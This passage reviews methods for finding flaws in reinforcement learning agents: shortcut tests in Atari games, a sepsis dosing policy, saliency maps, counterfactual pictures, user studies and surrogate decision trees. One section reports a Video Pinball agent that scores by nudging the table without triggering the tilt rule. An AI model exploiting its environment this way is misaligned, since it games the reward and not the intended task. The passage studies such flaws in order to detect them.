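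The agents may have failed because they met states unlike any in training, not because they had learned a shortcut. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent mostly stood still when its game began partly completed, and nobody concluded from this that it had been following a cue. People also have years of experience with balls, ladders and enemies, whereas the agent has seen only one version of one game. People's success at the easier games shows that those games are playable, but it doesn't explain why the agents fail.

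The study's own data allow a better test, because its agents receive different inputs. Some see the raw pixels. Others receive only the positions and other properties of objects, or frames in which everything except the objects is blank, a method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) introduced. When a variation changes only colours, the pixel agents do much worse, but the object-based agents are barely affected. The objection is therefore reasonable for colour changes. The pixel agents may have been relying on a colour, but they may equally have done worse because the picture was unfamiliar, and we can't tell which from the score.

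Changes to a game's dynamics are more revealing. If the Pong opponent stops moving after returning the ball, an object-based agent still receives ordinary positions for ordinary objects. Some of these agents coped with this change and others failed. Unfamiliar pixels can't explain the failures, and the difference between agents is consistent with only some of them using the opponent's position to decide how to move. An unfamiliar combination of familiar positions could also explain the failures, but that is a narrower explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concludes that object-based inputs help mainly with visual changes and don't fully remove shortcuts when the dynamics change.

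So the objection holds for some of the results but largely fails for others. A large score drop on an easier game shows that an agent hasn't learned the general task. To call the cause a shortcut, an inspector also has to show which cue the agent follows. The Pong experiments come close to showing this, but a table of score drops across 17 games does not.

In the latest follow-up, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules directly. Earlier modifications altered the original game's memory, which made it easy to remove the monkeys in Kangaroo but impossible to move the ladders. The team trained agents with one widely used algorithm on 15 of the rewritten games, then tested them on modified versions, where the agents typically did worse and rarely improved.

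Agents in the rewritten games also found the same shortcuts, for example in Kangaroo and Bankheist, so the shortcuts probably don't depend on a quirk of the software that runs the original games. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the new versions closely imitate the old rules and Quentin Delfosse worked on the SCoBots, COMET and JAXtari studies. Some permitted modifications also change the reward, for instance by turning bonuses into penalties. An agent can't detect this change, so if it keeps collecting the former bonuses, its lower score isn't evidence of a shortcut.

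The rewritten games run much faster. Training for 100 million steps takes under an hour from pixels on a single graphics processor, and under 17 minutes from lists of objects. An inspector therefore has time to train a control, like agent B in the grass-and-sand maze, on both the original and the modified game. If the control plays both well, the modified game isn't too hard for that kind of network, and the first agent's failure must come from what it learned in training.

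### Nudging the pinball table

Saliency maps were falsely reassuring in the Pong case, but they were more useful in an earlier study of Video Pinball. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) named this kind of shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers from the network's output to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the decision.

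A pinball player normally uses flippers at the bottom of the table to keep the ball in play. After long training, the agent's heat maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers found this odd, so they looked at the games that produced such maps. In those games, the agent brought the ball close to one of the switches without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch, scoring each time.

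A real pinball machine "tilts", ending the player's turn, if the player nudges the table too much. The Atari game has a tilt rule as well, but the agent had learned to nudge without triggering it. This is an excellent way to score points in the program, but it is a flaw, specifically an environment exploit, if the agent was meant to play pinball as it is played on a real table.

The researchers used the heat map to decide where to look and the recorded games to see what the agent was doing. The map alone would have been ambiguous, because a player aiming at a valuable switch might also attend to it. Placing the ball just above the flippers and seeing whether the agent could still play would have shown whether it had never learned to use them or had just found a better strategy.

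### Doses for patients with sepsis

Unlike a pinball agent that cheats, a flawed policy that recommends drugs can harm patients, and inspectors cannot test it by putting patients into unusual states. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, trained such a policy on hospital records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours the policy recommends one of five dose levels for each, which makes 25 combinations. It receives a reward if the patient survives.

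To keep the problem manageable, the researchers grouped patients' measurements into 750 states. The policy is a table with one row per state, short enough for a person to read. But each state is a cluster of patients with similar values on dozens of measurements, so a row has no obvious medical meaning, and interpreting it requires going back to actual patients.

The original study reported that patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched those the policy would have chosen, and it estimated that the policy was better on average than the doctors. Such estimates give extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy, and can depend on very few people. For example, if doctors agreed with a policy on one decision in three, and each agreement were independent, about one patient in 59,000 would have treatment that matched the policy for ten decisions in a row.

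Jeter and colleagues (2019) responded with *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* They followed the doses the policy recommended for individual patients as their condition changed, rather than relying on the average, and used medical knowledge to question whether those doses made sense. For instance, vasopressors treat dangerously low blood pressure, so a recommendation to withhold them from a patient in that state would need a good explanation.

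*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018) had already described how a policy learned from records can go wrong in this way. The policies in its sepsis example tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with death in the records. The algorithm can therefore rate an option doctors almost never try above treatments with known bad outcomes. Such a policy would be based on mistaking a sign of severe illness for a cause of death, but no experiment on the records can separate the two, because they contain hardly any untreated patients who were as sick.

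Later work turned some medical objections into explicit checks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia and colleagues, 2020) examined a related policy that considered only the patient's current state. Doctors raise or lower vasopressors gradually because a sudden large change can harm the patient. When a policy doesn't take the last dose into account, a slight change in the patient's condition can cross a decision boundary and make the policy jump to a very different dose. The researchers checked for such jumps and modified the training method to reduce them.

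In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues, who included members of the original team, defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and counted unsafe decisions in stored records. The original policy made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in three situations, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. They then changed the reward to penalise unsafe decisions, and the retrained policy was safer by the same measure without an apparent loss in performance. These results are a fair answer to the charge that the policy is generally less safe than doctors, but they don't settle whether any particular recommendation is right. The checks cover only hazards the experts thought to list, and nobody can tell from the records how the patients would have fared on the policy's doses.

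## Studies of whether people can spot a flawed agent

The specialists who found the shortcut in the Pong agents and questioned the sepsis policy's doses could take as long as they needed. People deciding whether to use an agent often know less about it and have less time. Several teams have tested whether such people can recognise a flawed agent or work out what an agent responds to, usually by showing them how it plays along with a picture of what affects its choices.

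### What a saliency map measures

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* makes its saliency maps by blurring small patches all over a game frame, one at a time, and measuring how much each blur changes the output of the agent's network. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, removes information about its exact position. The patches that change the output most when blurred appear brightest on the map.

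The output here is a set of *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into a probability for each action. If u_a is the logit of action a for the original frame and u′_a is its logit for the blurred one, the brightness of the patch is

S = ½ Σ (u_a − u′_a)², summed over all actions a.

This formula doesn't measure whether the blur moves the agent across a decision boundary. Suppose there are two actions, with logits 1 and 0. If blurring one patch swaps the logits, the agent's preferred action changes, and S = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If blurring another patch raises both logits by 2, then S = ½ × (4 + 4) = 4, so that patch is four times as bright. But the second blur doesn't change the action probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

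### Hint pixels

To test whether their saliency maps could expose a shortcut, the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert agent and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame. For one group, the hints showed the expert's most probable move. The researchers called these agents overfit because they could score well by reading the hints. A control group received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

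They then surveyed 31 students about two agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The students watched plain videos of an overfit agent and a control, then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time they answered which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
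| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students also identified the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. Every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may come from watching the videos twice.

This flaw was also unusually easy to show on a map. The hint pixels were separate from the game, and a sound player had no reason to look at them, so a bright patch there was suspicious. In Pong, the misleading cue was the opponent's paddle, which a sound player might well watch too, and the flawed agents' maps looked normal.

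### Testing the stories people tell about maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but people have to infer why. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

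Atrey and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim from a saliency map state which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. An investigator can then change the game and see whether the map changes as it should if the claim is true. The team did this with rewritten versions of Atari games in which they could move the objects. Blurring a patch of the image, by contrast, does not change the game itself and may produce a picture that the game could never show.

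The researchers tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. Strong players often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks in a row. One agent's map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support the claim. The researchers mirrored the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side, and in a second version they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The bright area did not reappear around the moved tunnel in the same way. They concluded that neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original map.

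The test refutes the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, much as moving the coin in CoinRun refuted the idea that the agent was seeking the coin. It doesn't prove that the agent ignored the tunnel in the original frame, because an agent that always digs on one side has little experience of gaps on the other and may have learned to respond to a gap in one place only.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* contains a good example of exploratory use. Its maps showed that some weak Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts. The maps didn't establish the cause, but they led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they noticed that an agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

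### Drawing a counterfactual state

A counterfactual state should be more informative than a saliency map, since it shows a change that flips the agent's action. The difficulty is producing one that a person can read. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, first tried an existing method that edits pixels. Its pictures were either identical to the original frame or full of specks like the snow on an old television. They then built a system that redraws the whole frame:

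1. An encoder network compresses a frame into 16 numbers. A generator network redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training penalises the squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels.
2. With only this penalty, the generator learns to ignore the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers are enough to redraw the frame. So a third network, the discriminator, tries to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and its own penalty is the squared error of its predictions. A further term rewards the encoder for keeping the discriminator as uncertain as possible. The encoder therefore strips out whatever relates to the agent's choice, and the generator has to get this information from the probabilities.
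3. A separate pair of networks learns a compact code for the agent's own internal state. One penalty makes the code accurate enough to rebuild that state. Another keeps the codes in a regular arrangement, so that moving a short way from one code leads to another plausible state and not to nonsense.
4. To create a counterfactual state for a different action a′, the program starts from the code z₀ of the current state and looks for a nearby code z that makes a′ more likely. It does this by minimising ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z)), where the first term keeps the change small and the second falls as the probability of a′ rises. The program converts z back into action probabilities and gives them to the generator, together with the 16 numbers from the original frame.

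The generator then draws a frame that resembles the original except in the features associated with the new action. In one example from Q\*bert, a neighbouring cube changes to the colour of a cube already visited, and the agent's move changes with it. Some frames are less convincing, such as one from Seaquest that contains two submarines, though the game only ever shows one.

Thirty people rated how real frames of Space Invaders looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Actual frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the system 1.93.

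### Two Space Invaders agents

The main study tested whether these pictures help people find a flaw. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, hides behind barriers and shoots at descending aliens. The researchers tried several ways to make a flawed agent that looked normal. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. No agent learned to play well with the aliens hidden. Finally, the researchers hid the agent's ship from it. After 160 million steps of training, this agent scored almost as well as the normal one.

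Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning each played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and answered which of the two had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then examined 20 game situations, ten per agent. For each situation, they saw a counterfactual picture and highlights marking what had changed, and ticked the objects they thought the agent attended to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the two questions again.

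Half of the participants saw generated pictures. The other half saw real frames, which the program picked from 25 million recorded ones by finding the frame closest to the current one, in terms of the agent's internal state, where the agent had acted differently. The table gives the number of people in each group of 30:

| Answer | Generated, before | Generated, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
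|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also named the right flaw | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

The generated pictures made a large difference. The fall from 63% to 47% with real frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the real frames may have confused people or just failed to help. One passage of the paper reports that the real frames significantly improved identification, which contradicts its table. The real frames were the closest matches among 25 million, but they often differed from the original in many ways, and a few came from just after the game had restarted. Some participants could not tell which difference was supposed to matter.

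After watching only the videos, 36 of the 60 participants correctly picked the flawed agent and 19 picked the other one, although Olson and colleagues write that people could not identify it just by watching. If everyone who answered had been guessing, a result this good would occur less than 2% of the time, so the videos probably contained a slight clue. But before the explanations, nobody correctly identified both the agent and its flaw. Guessing both answers gives a one in eight chance of being right, which would produce seven or eight correct diagnoses among 60 people. Presumably it didn't occur to anyone that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship.

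### Why inaccurate pictures helped

The system does not check whether the agent would choose a′ if it saw the finished picture. Huber and colleagues later ran this check on the same two agents. The generated picture produced the intended action 18% of the time for the normal agent and 17% for the flawed one. Choosing at random among the six actions in Space Invaders would match the target about 17% of the time. The check is imperfect because the agents normally receive four successive frames, and Huber and colleagues had to supply the same picture four times, but most of these pictures were probably not counterfactual states.

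Huber and colleagues suggest why people did well anyway. The system changes objects that are associated with the agent's choice and leaves the others alone. In the flawed agent's pictures, the ship never moved. Participants could find the flaw by using the chart to see which object stayed put, without learning where any decision boundary was.

The pictures were therefore useful for finding a blind spot, but they would be less useful for finding a shortcut. Someone inspecting the Pong agents, for instance, has to know that moving the opponent's paddle changes the agent's action even when the ball stays where it is. A picture that leaves the action unchanged can't show this.

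The comparison between the two agents was also not quite even, because Olson and colleagues doubled the weight on the encoder's uncertainty term for the flawed agent, from 50 to 100, to make the changes in its pictures easier to see. Anyone using the method on an unfamiliar agent would have to choose this weight without knowing what the pictures should show.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

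Huber and colleagues designed a method to change the agent's action more reliably. It adapts a type of network that translates photographs from one category to another, for example turning horses into zebras while leaving the background unchanged. They treated each of the agent's decision regions as a category, so translating a frame from "move left" to "move right" should change whatever the agent's choice depends on and preserve everything else.

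The method trains a generator and a discriminator together, with three kinds of penalty. The first penalises the generator when the discriminator can distinguish its pictures from real frames. For the second, the discriminator learns to predict the agent's action from real frames, and the generator is penalised when the discriminator doesn't assign its pictures to the new action. For the third, the generator translates each picture back to the original action and is penalised for any difference from the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes.

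The pictures led to the intended action 70% of the time for the normal Space Invaders agent and 53% for the flawed one. For three Pac-Man agents, the rates were between 46% and 59%, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. The researchers removed duplicate frames and used equal numbers of frames for each action. Without these steps, the rate for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

A large share of the pictures still failed to change the agent's action, possibly because the generator trains against the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself. Training against the imitation lets the method work without access to the agent's internals. An inspector who can run the agent should test each picture on it and discard those that fail.

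### Understanding an agent and choosing between agents

Huber and colleagues tested the pictures on a harder task than identifying which of two agents is broken. They trained three Pac-Man agents, none of them defective, with different rewards. One went for the power pills, which turn ghosts blue and edible, another mainly chased the blue ghosts, and the third avoided ghosts to stay alive. Participants saw five situations per agent and selected the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point for each agent they got right.

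People who saw no counterfactual pictures averaged 0.8 points out of 3, those who saw pictures from the older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw pictures from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant.

The exclusions may have exaggerated the benefit. The team recruited 30 people per group and dropped anyone who never looked at the pictures, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. That left 23 people in the group with the new pictures, 28 in the group with the old ones and all 30 in the group without pictures. Careless participants were harder to exclude from that last group because it had no pictures to skip.

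The participants then chose which agent they wanted to play for them, first to score as many points as possible and then to survive as long as possible. The explanations made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowing the game. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Someone might therefore describe both strategies correctly and still pick the wrong agent.

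Participants who saw the new counterfactual pictures were no more satisfied with what they had seen than participants who saw no counterfactuals, and those who saw the older method's pictures were less satisfied than those who saw none. Some people complained about visual glitches. Understanding improved even though satisfaction did not, so asking users whether an explanation helped would have been misleading here.

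### What counts as a small change

Both methods try to change a frame as little as possible, but people may not want the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) investigated this for automated decisions such as credit applications. In a pilot study with 20 people, participants preferred the explanation that closeness measures would select in only 63.81% of cases. This casts doubt on closeness as a measure of quality, although the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them find a flaw.

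*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) defines closeness between states by what can happen in the environment, since two frames may look alike even when it takes many moves to get from one to the other. Its program searches over sequences of moves from the current state and favours counterfactual states that take few moves to reach, that the agent's own policy is likely to lead to, and that produce the desired action reliably even when the environment is partly random. It keeps only states in which the agent does choose that action, so every result is a true counterfactual state, but it found none in about a quarter of cases in the paper's main test environment.

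A user study compared RACCER's explanations with the translated pictures from Huber and colleagues' method. It used a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees or walls in its way. The 121 people included in the analysis saw explanations and then predicted the agent's next action in new situations. Those with RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time and those with the translated pictures 70.94%, a significant difference. There was no group without explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helps.

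Participants also had to choose between an agent that avoids chopping down walls and one that finishes as fast as possible. They chose correctly 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with the pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between RACCER and the pictures was not significant. As in the Pac-Man study, the explanations that worked better for another task were no better for choosing an agent.

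RACCER favors reachable states. This makes sense for advising users, but it is a drawback when checking whether an agent relies on a shortcut, because the agent seldom reaches states in which two cues conflict. In the T-maze, for example, RACCER could reach the other side of the corridor, but it would rate the route as unlikely under the agent's policy.

All of these results come from simple games. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods to such agents only in simplified settings like grid worlds and Atari games.

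### From a known flaw to an unknown one

The Space Invaders study gives the best evidence that explanations can help ordinary people find a flaw, but its participants had help that someone assessing a new agent may not have. They knew that exactly one of two agents was faulty and that the object it could not see was one of four. They also had a sound agent for comparison.

A forced choice between two agents doesn't measure false alarms, because picking one agent as flawed clears the other. Judging a single agent is also harder. Under the standard equal-variance model of signal detection theory, a person who picks the flawed agent in 90% of pairs would classify about 82% of single agents correctly. If 5 agents in 100 were flawed, this person would flag about 4 of them and about 17 of the 95 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. These figures are illustrative, and the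 90% is uncertain because, with 27 correct answers out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

All 60 participants also judged the same two agents, and the study covered only one kind of flaw. Testing more people would give a more precise success rate for this pair, but it wouldn't show whether the method works for other agents, or for a flaw that involves using an object wrongly rather than failing to see it. That would require testing many agents, some sound and others with varied flaws, and letting participants answer that nothing is wrong.

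Some recent studies use more realistic tasks, although they too give people a starting point. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asks non-experts to identify which features of an agent's surroundings caused an unexpected or undesirable action, so participants start from a visible failure. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people correct a real robot arm carrying a mug. The study compares watching the robot's mistakes with reading an explanation that identifies the feature the robot has not learned to handle. Participants know all four objectives from the start, including keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop.

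*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for suspicious behaviour themselves. Users fill in a form to describe the clips they want to see, such as those where the agent starts in one lane of a motorway and ends in another while staying behind a car. The system translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and retrieves matching clips from a library of recorded runs. For the road-crossing game Frogger, the form allows almost 11 billion requests. The researchers noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could investigate this by asking for clips where it hops backwards even though the road ahead is clear.

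In a debugging task, participants with some knowledge of AI did better with this system than with a fixed selection of clips. Amitai and colleagues also observed these participants forming hypotheses about the agent, then confirming or rejecting them. But the system's library contains only clips of what the agent has already done, so if two cues agreed in every recorded run, users cannot retrieve a clip in which they conflict.

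### Experts looking for flaws that nobody had planted

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for flaws in an agent where none had been deliberately planted. Five people who had helped build the agent or its software spent about four hours trying to find as many flaws as they could. The agent plays Tug of War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes to attack the other side's bases.

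At each decision, this agent considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's, and predicts the state that would follow each combination. It then repeats this from each predicted state, with 5 of its own actions and 3 of its opponent's. The result is a tree of up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures, each with an estimated chance of winning. The predictions use quantities that people understand, such as the health of a base, so the team could check any branch.

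Nobody could check 3,000 futures for every decision, so the team started with 13 games that the agent had lost. They concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, or where the estimates varied widely between actions. Several of the predictions at these moments were impossible. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent gained soldiers that it had no building to produce. In a third, the agent predicted that it would lose its base, but it still planned for the next turn and estimated that it had some chance of winning.

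The experts knew the rules of the game, so they could recognise a violation without a list of possible flaws or knowledge of the best action. Lam and colleagues note that these errors were not necessarily visible in the action the agent chose, so a map of its decision regions could have missed them.

Once the team had described a flaw in general terms, they could write a script to find it. The script searched every tree from six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the six, the agent had made such a prediction at the decision just before it lost, and some of the predicted gains exceeded 10%. The team suspected that the agent had seen too few states with badly damaged bases, because late in training it usually won, and they recommended more practice in those states. They didn't report the same check on games that the agent won, so it is unclear whether the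 error contributed to the defeats.

The study had no comparison group, and its inspectors knew the system far better than an outside assessor would. Because nobody had planted the agent's flaws, the team had no full list of them and could not calculate what fraction they had found in those four hours.

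## Turning a policy into readable rules

A *surrogate policy* is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short formula, fitted to an agent's choices so that people can read the decision boundary directly. It covers many situations, whereas each picture or clip in these studies shows an agent in only one.

### A tree with one split

A decision tree, like those Delfosse and colleagues fitted to their SCoBots, is a series of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. The tests end at leaves, which each specify an action.

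The imaginary agent from the grass-and-sand maze always goes left on sand and right on grass. An inspector runs it 50 times in each of the four combinations of floor and pill position. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, then looks for the test that best separates the 200 runs by action. CART can measure this with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action in a group. The impurity is 0 if every run in the group has the same action and 0.5 if the runs are split evenly between two actions.

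| Test | Left turns if yes | Left turns if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pill on the left? | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Is the floor sand? | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |

CART splits on the floor and stops, because each group now contains only one action. The finished tree reads "sand: go left; grass: go right". The pill should determine the action but does not appear in the tree, so this single split shows that the agent relies on the floor and ignores the pill.

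### VIPER and the error in toy Pong

Much of the later work on decision trees builds on VIPER, a method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They chose trees mainly because software can prove properties of a tree that it can't feasibly prove of a neural network.

The obvious way to build a tree is to record the network's games and fit the tree to them. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited, where the tree has no data. VIPER deals with this by repeating four steps:

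1. The latest tree plays some games, and the program records the states. (In the first round, the network plays.)
2. The program asks the network which action it would take in each state and adds the answers to the data.
3. It draws a training set that favours states where a mistake is costly. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the return the network expects from s minus the return it expects after the worst action there.
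4. It fits a new tree with CART. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

For Atari Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Even the smaller tree contains 384 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace how such a tree reached an action, but people can't work through a deep tree without help.

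This difficulty doesn't apply to a computer, because each leaf covers a box-shaped set of states. A program can calculate the distance from a given state to the nearest box with a different action, which is the state's distance from the decision boundary. This took less than 2.9 seconds per state for the Pong tree. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached the one-hour time limit on the fifth.

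Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a tree never loses. They used a toy version of Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, because the proof requires exact equations for how the ball moves. A neural network played it perfectly in 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. They had a solver search for any permitted starting state from which the tree would miss the ball. It found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth. The researchers traced the miss to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer was enough for the solver to prove that the tree never loses.

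The perfect test score had hidden this error in the tree. The original network did not fail in that situation, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether it fails in others. A proof about a surrogate is valuable to someone who plans to use the surrogate in place of the network, but for someone inspecting the network, a flaw in the surrogate only suggests where to look.

### Dividing the credit between two features

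Another approach first measures how much each feature contributes to the agent's choice. The usual measure is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the features of a state and the winnings are the agent's output. Let v(C) be the average output when only the features in the set C are known. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

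φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

This is the change in output from learning feature 1, averaged over learning it first and learning it second. With n features, the average covers all n! orders.

The junction agent that follows the lit lamp and ignores the goal provides an example. Its output is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn. Suppose the goal and the lit lamp are both on the right, as they were in half of its training runs:

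- With nothing known, the average output is 0.
- With only the lamp known, it is 1.
- With only the goal known, it is also 1, because the lit lamp was on the right in every training state with the goal on the right.
- With both known, it is 1.

Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½, so the goal gets half the credit for a decision it didn't affect.

This happens because v(C) is an average over states the agent visits. If the unknown feature takes a random value, independent of the known one, knowing only the goal gives an average of 0. The goal's Shapley value becomes 0 and the lamp's becomes 1, which is correct. However, this calculation uses the agent's output in artificial states, where goal and lamp disagree. Many researchers avoid such states because the agent never trained on them, but an inspector looking for a shortcut needs them.

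### Boundary points in Ms. Pac-Man

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, define Shapley values in the first way, by averaging over visited states. They extend SILVER, an earlier method for simple tasks with two actions, to Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, their method works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the last four frames into 16 numbers, which serve as the features.
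2. The agent plays 1,000 games. For each sampled state, a program calculates the Shapley values of the 16 features, giving a list of 16 numbers called a Shapley vector.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into nine clusters, one for each action. It places nine centres so that the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
4. Nine clusters form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. For each pair, the program finds a boundary point, the vector X whose squared distances to the two centres, ‖X − μᵢ‖² and ‖X − μⱼ‖², are most nearly equal.
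5. It looks up the state that each of these vectors came from and asks the agent which action it takes there. This is the "RL-guided labeling". The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters.
6. It fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the 36 labelled states.

RoadRunner, a chase game with 18 actions, has 153 pairs.

Step 3 is the weak point. K-means receives no information about actions, so a cluster may not correspond to a single action. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the worked example of the logistic rule has scores for only four of the nine actions. Either the agent uses few actions and nine clusters are too many, or the 36 points missed most of the actions. A point midway between two centres may also be closer to a third, and the agent may not be undecided there. Asking the agent for its action corrects the point's label but doesn't move the point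 to a real decision boundary. Comparing the agent's action probabilities at each point would show whether the point is near a boundary.

Qian and Zhao tested agents trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree scored slightly higher than the PPO agent it was fitted to, and the surrogates for the other two agents scored marginally lower than the agents themselves. In RoadRunner, the trees for DQN and A2C scored slightly higher than the agents, while every surrogate for PPO scored lower. Linear regression was usually the weakest surrogate. It produces a single number and converts it to an action number, which treats action 7 as if it lay between actions 6 and 8, although the numbering is arbitrary.

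A surrogate can score as well as the agent without its rules describing the agent. *Fidelity* is the share of states in which the two choose the same action. The DQN tree in RoadRunner scored better than its agent with a fidelity of only 54.7%, while a logistic rule in Ms. Pac-Man played poorly despite a fidelity of 82.9%. A tree that disagrees with the agent in almost half of states is a different policy, so its rules are poor evidence about the agent's flaws.

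The rules are also hard to interpret. One path through the PPO tree chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. A reader could see every rule in such a tree and still not recognise a shortcut.

### Fitting all the visited states

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop the clusters and boundary points in a follow-up, *ReShap*. They record every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes, along with its action, and fit the surrogate to all of them. They reason that a few points chosen by geometry may not represent what the agent does, whereas the full record covers the states it actually encounters. They still calculate Shapley values, but only to help explain the result.

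The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. It adds LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft:

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
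| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

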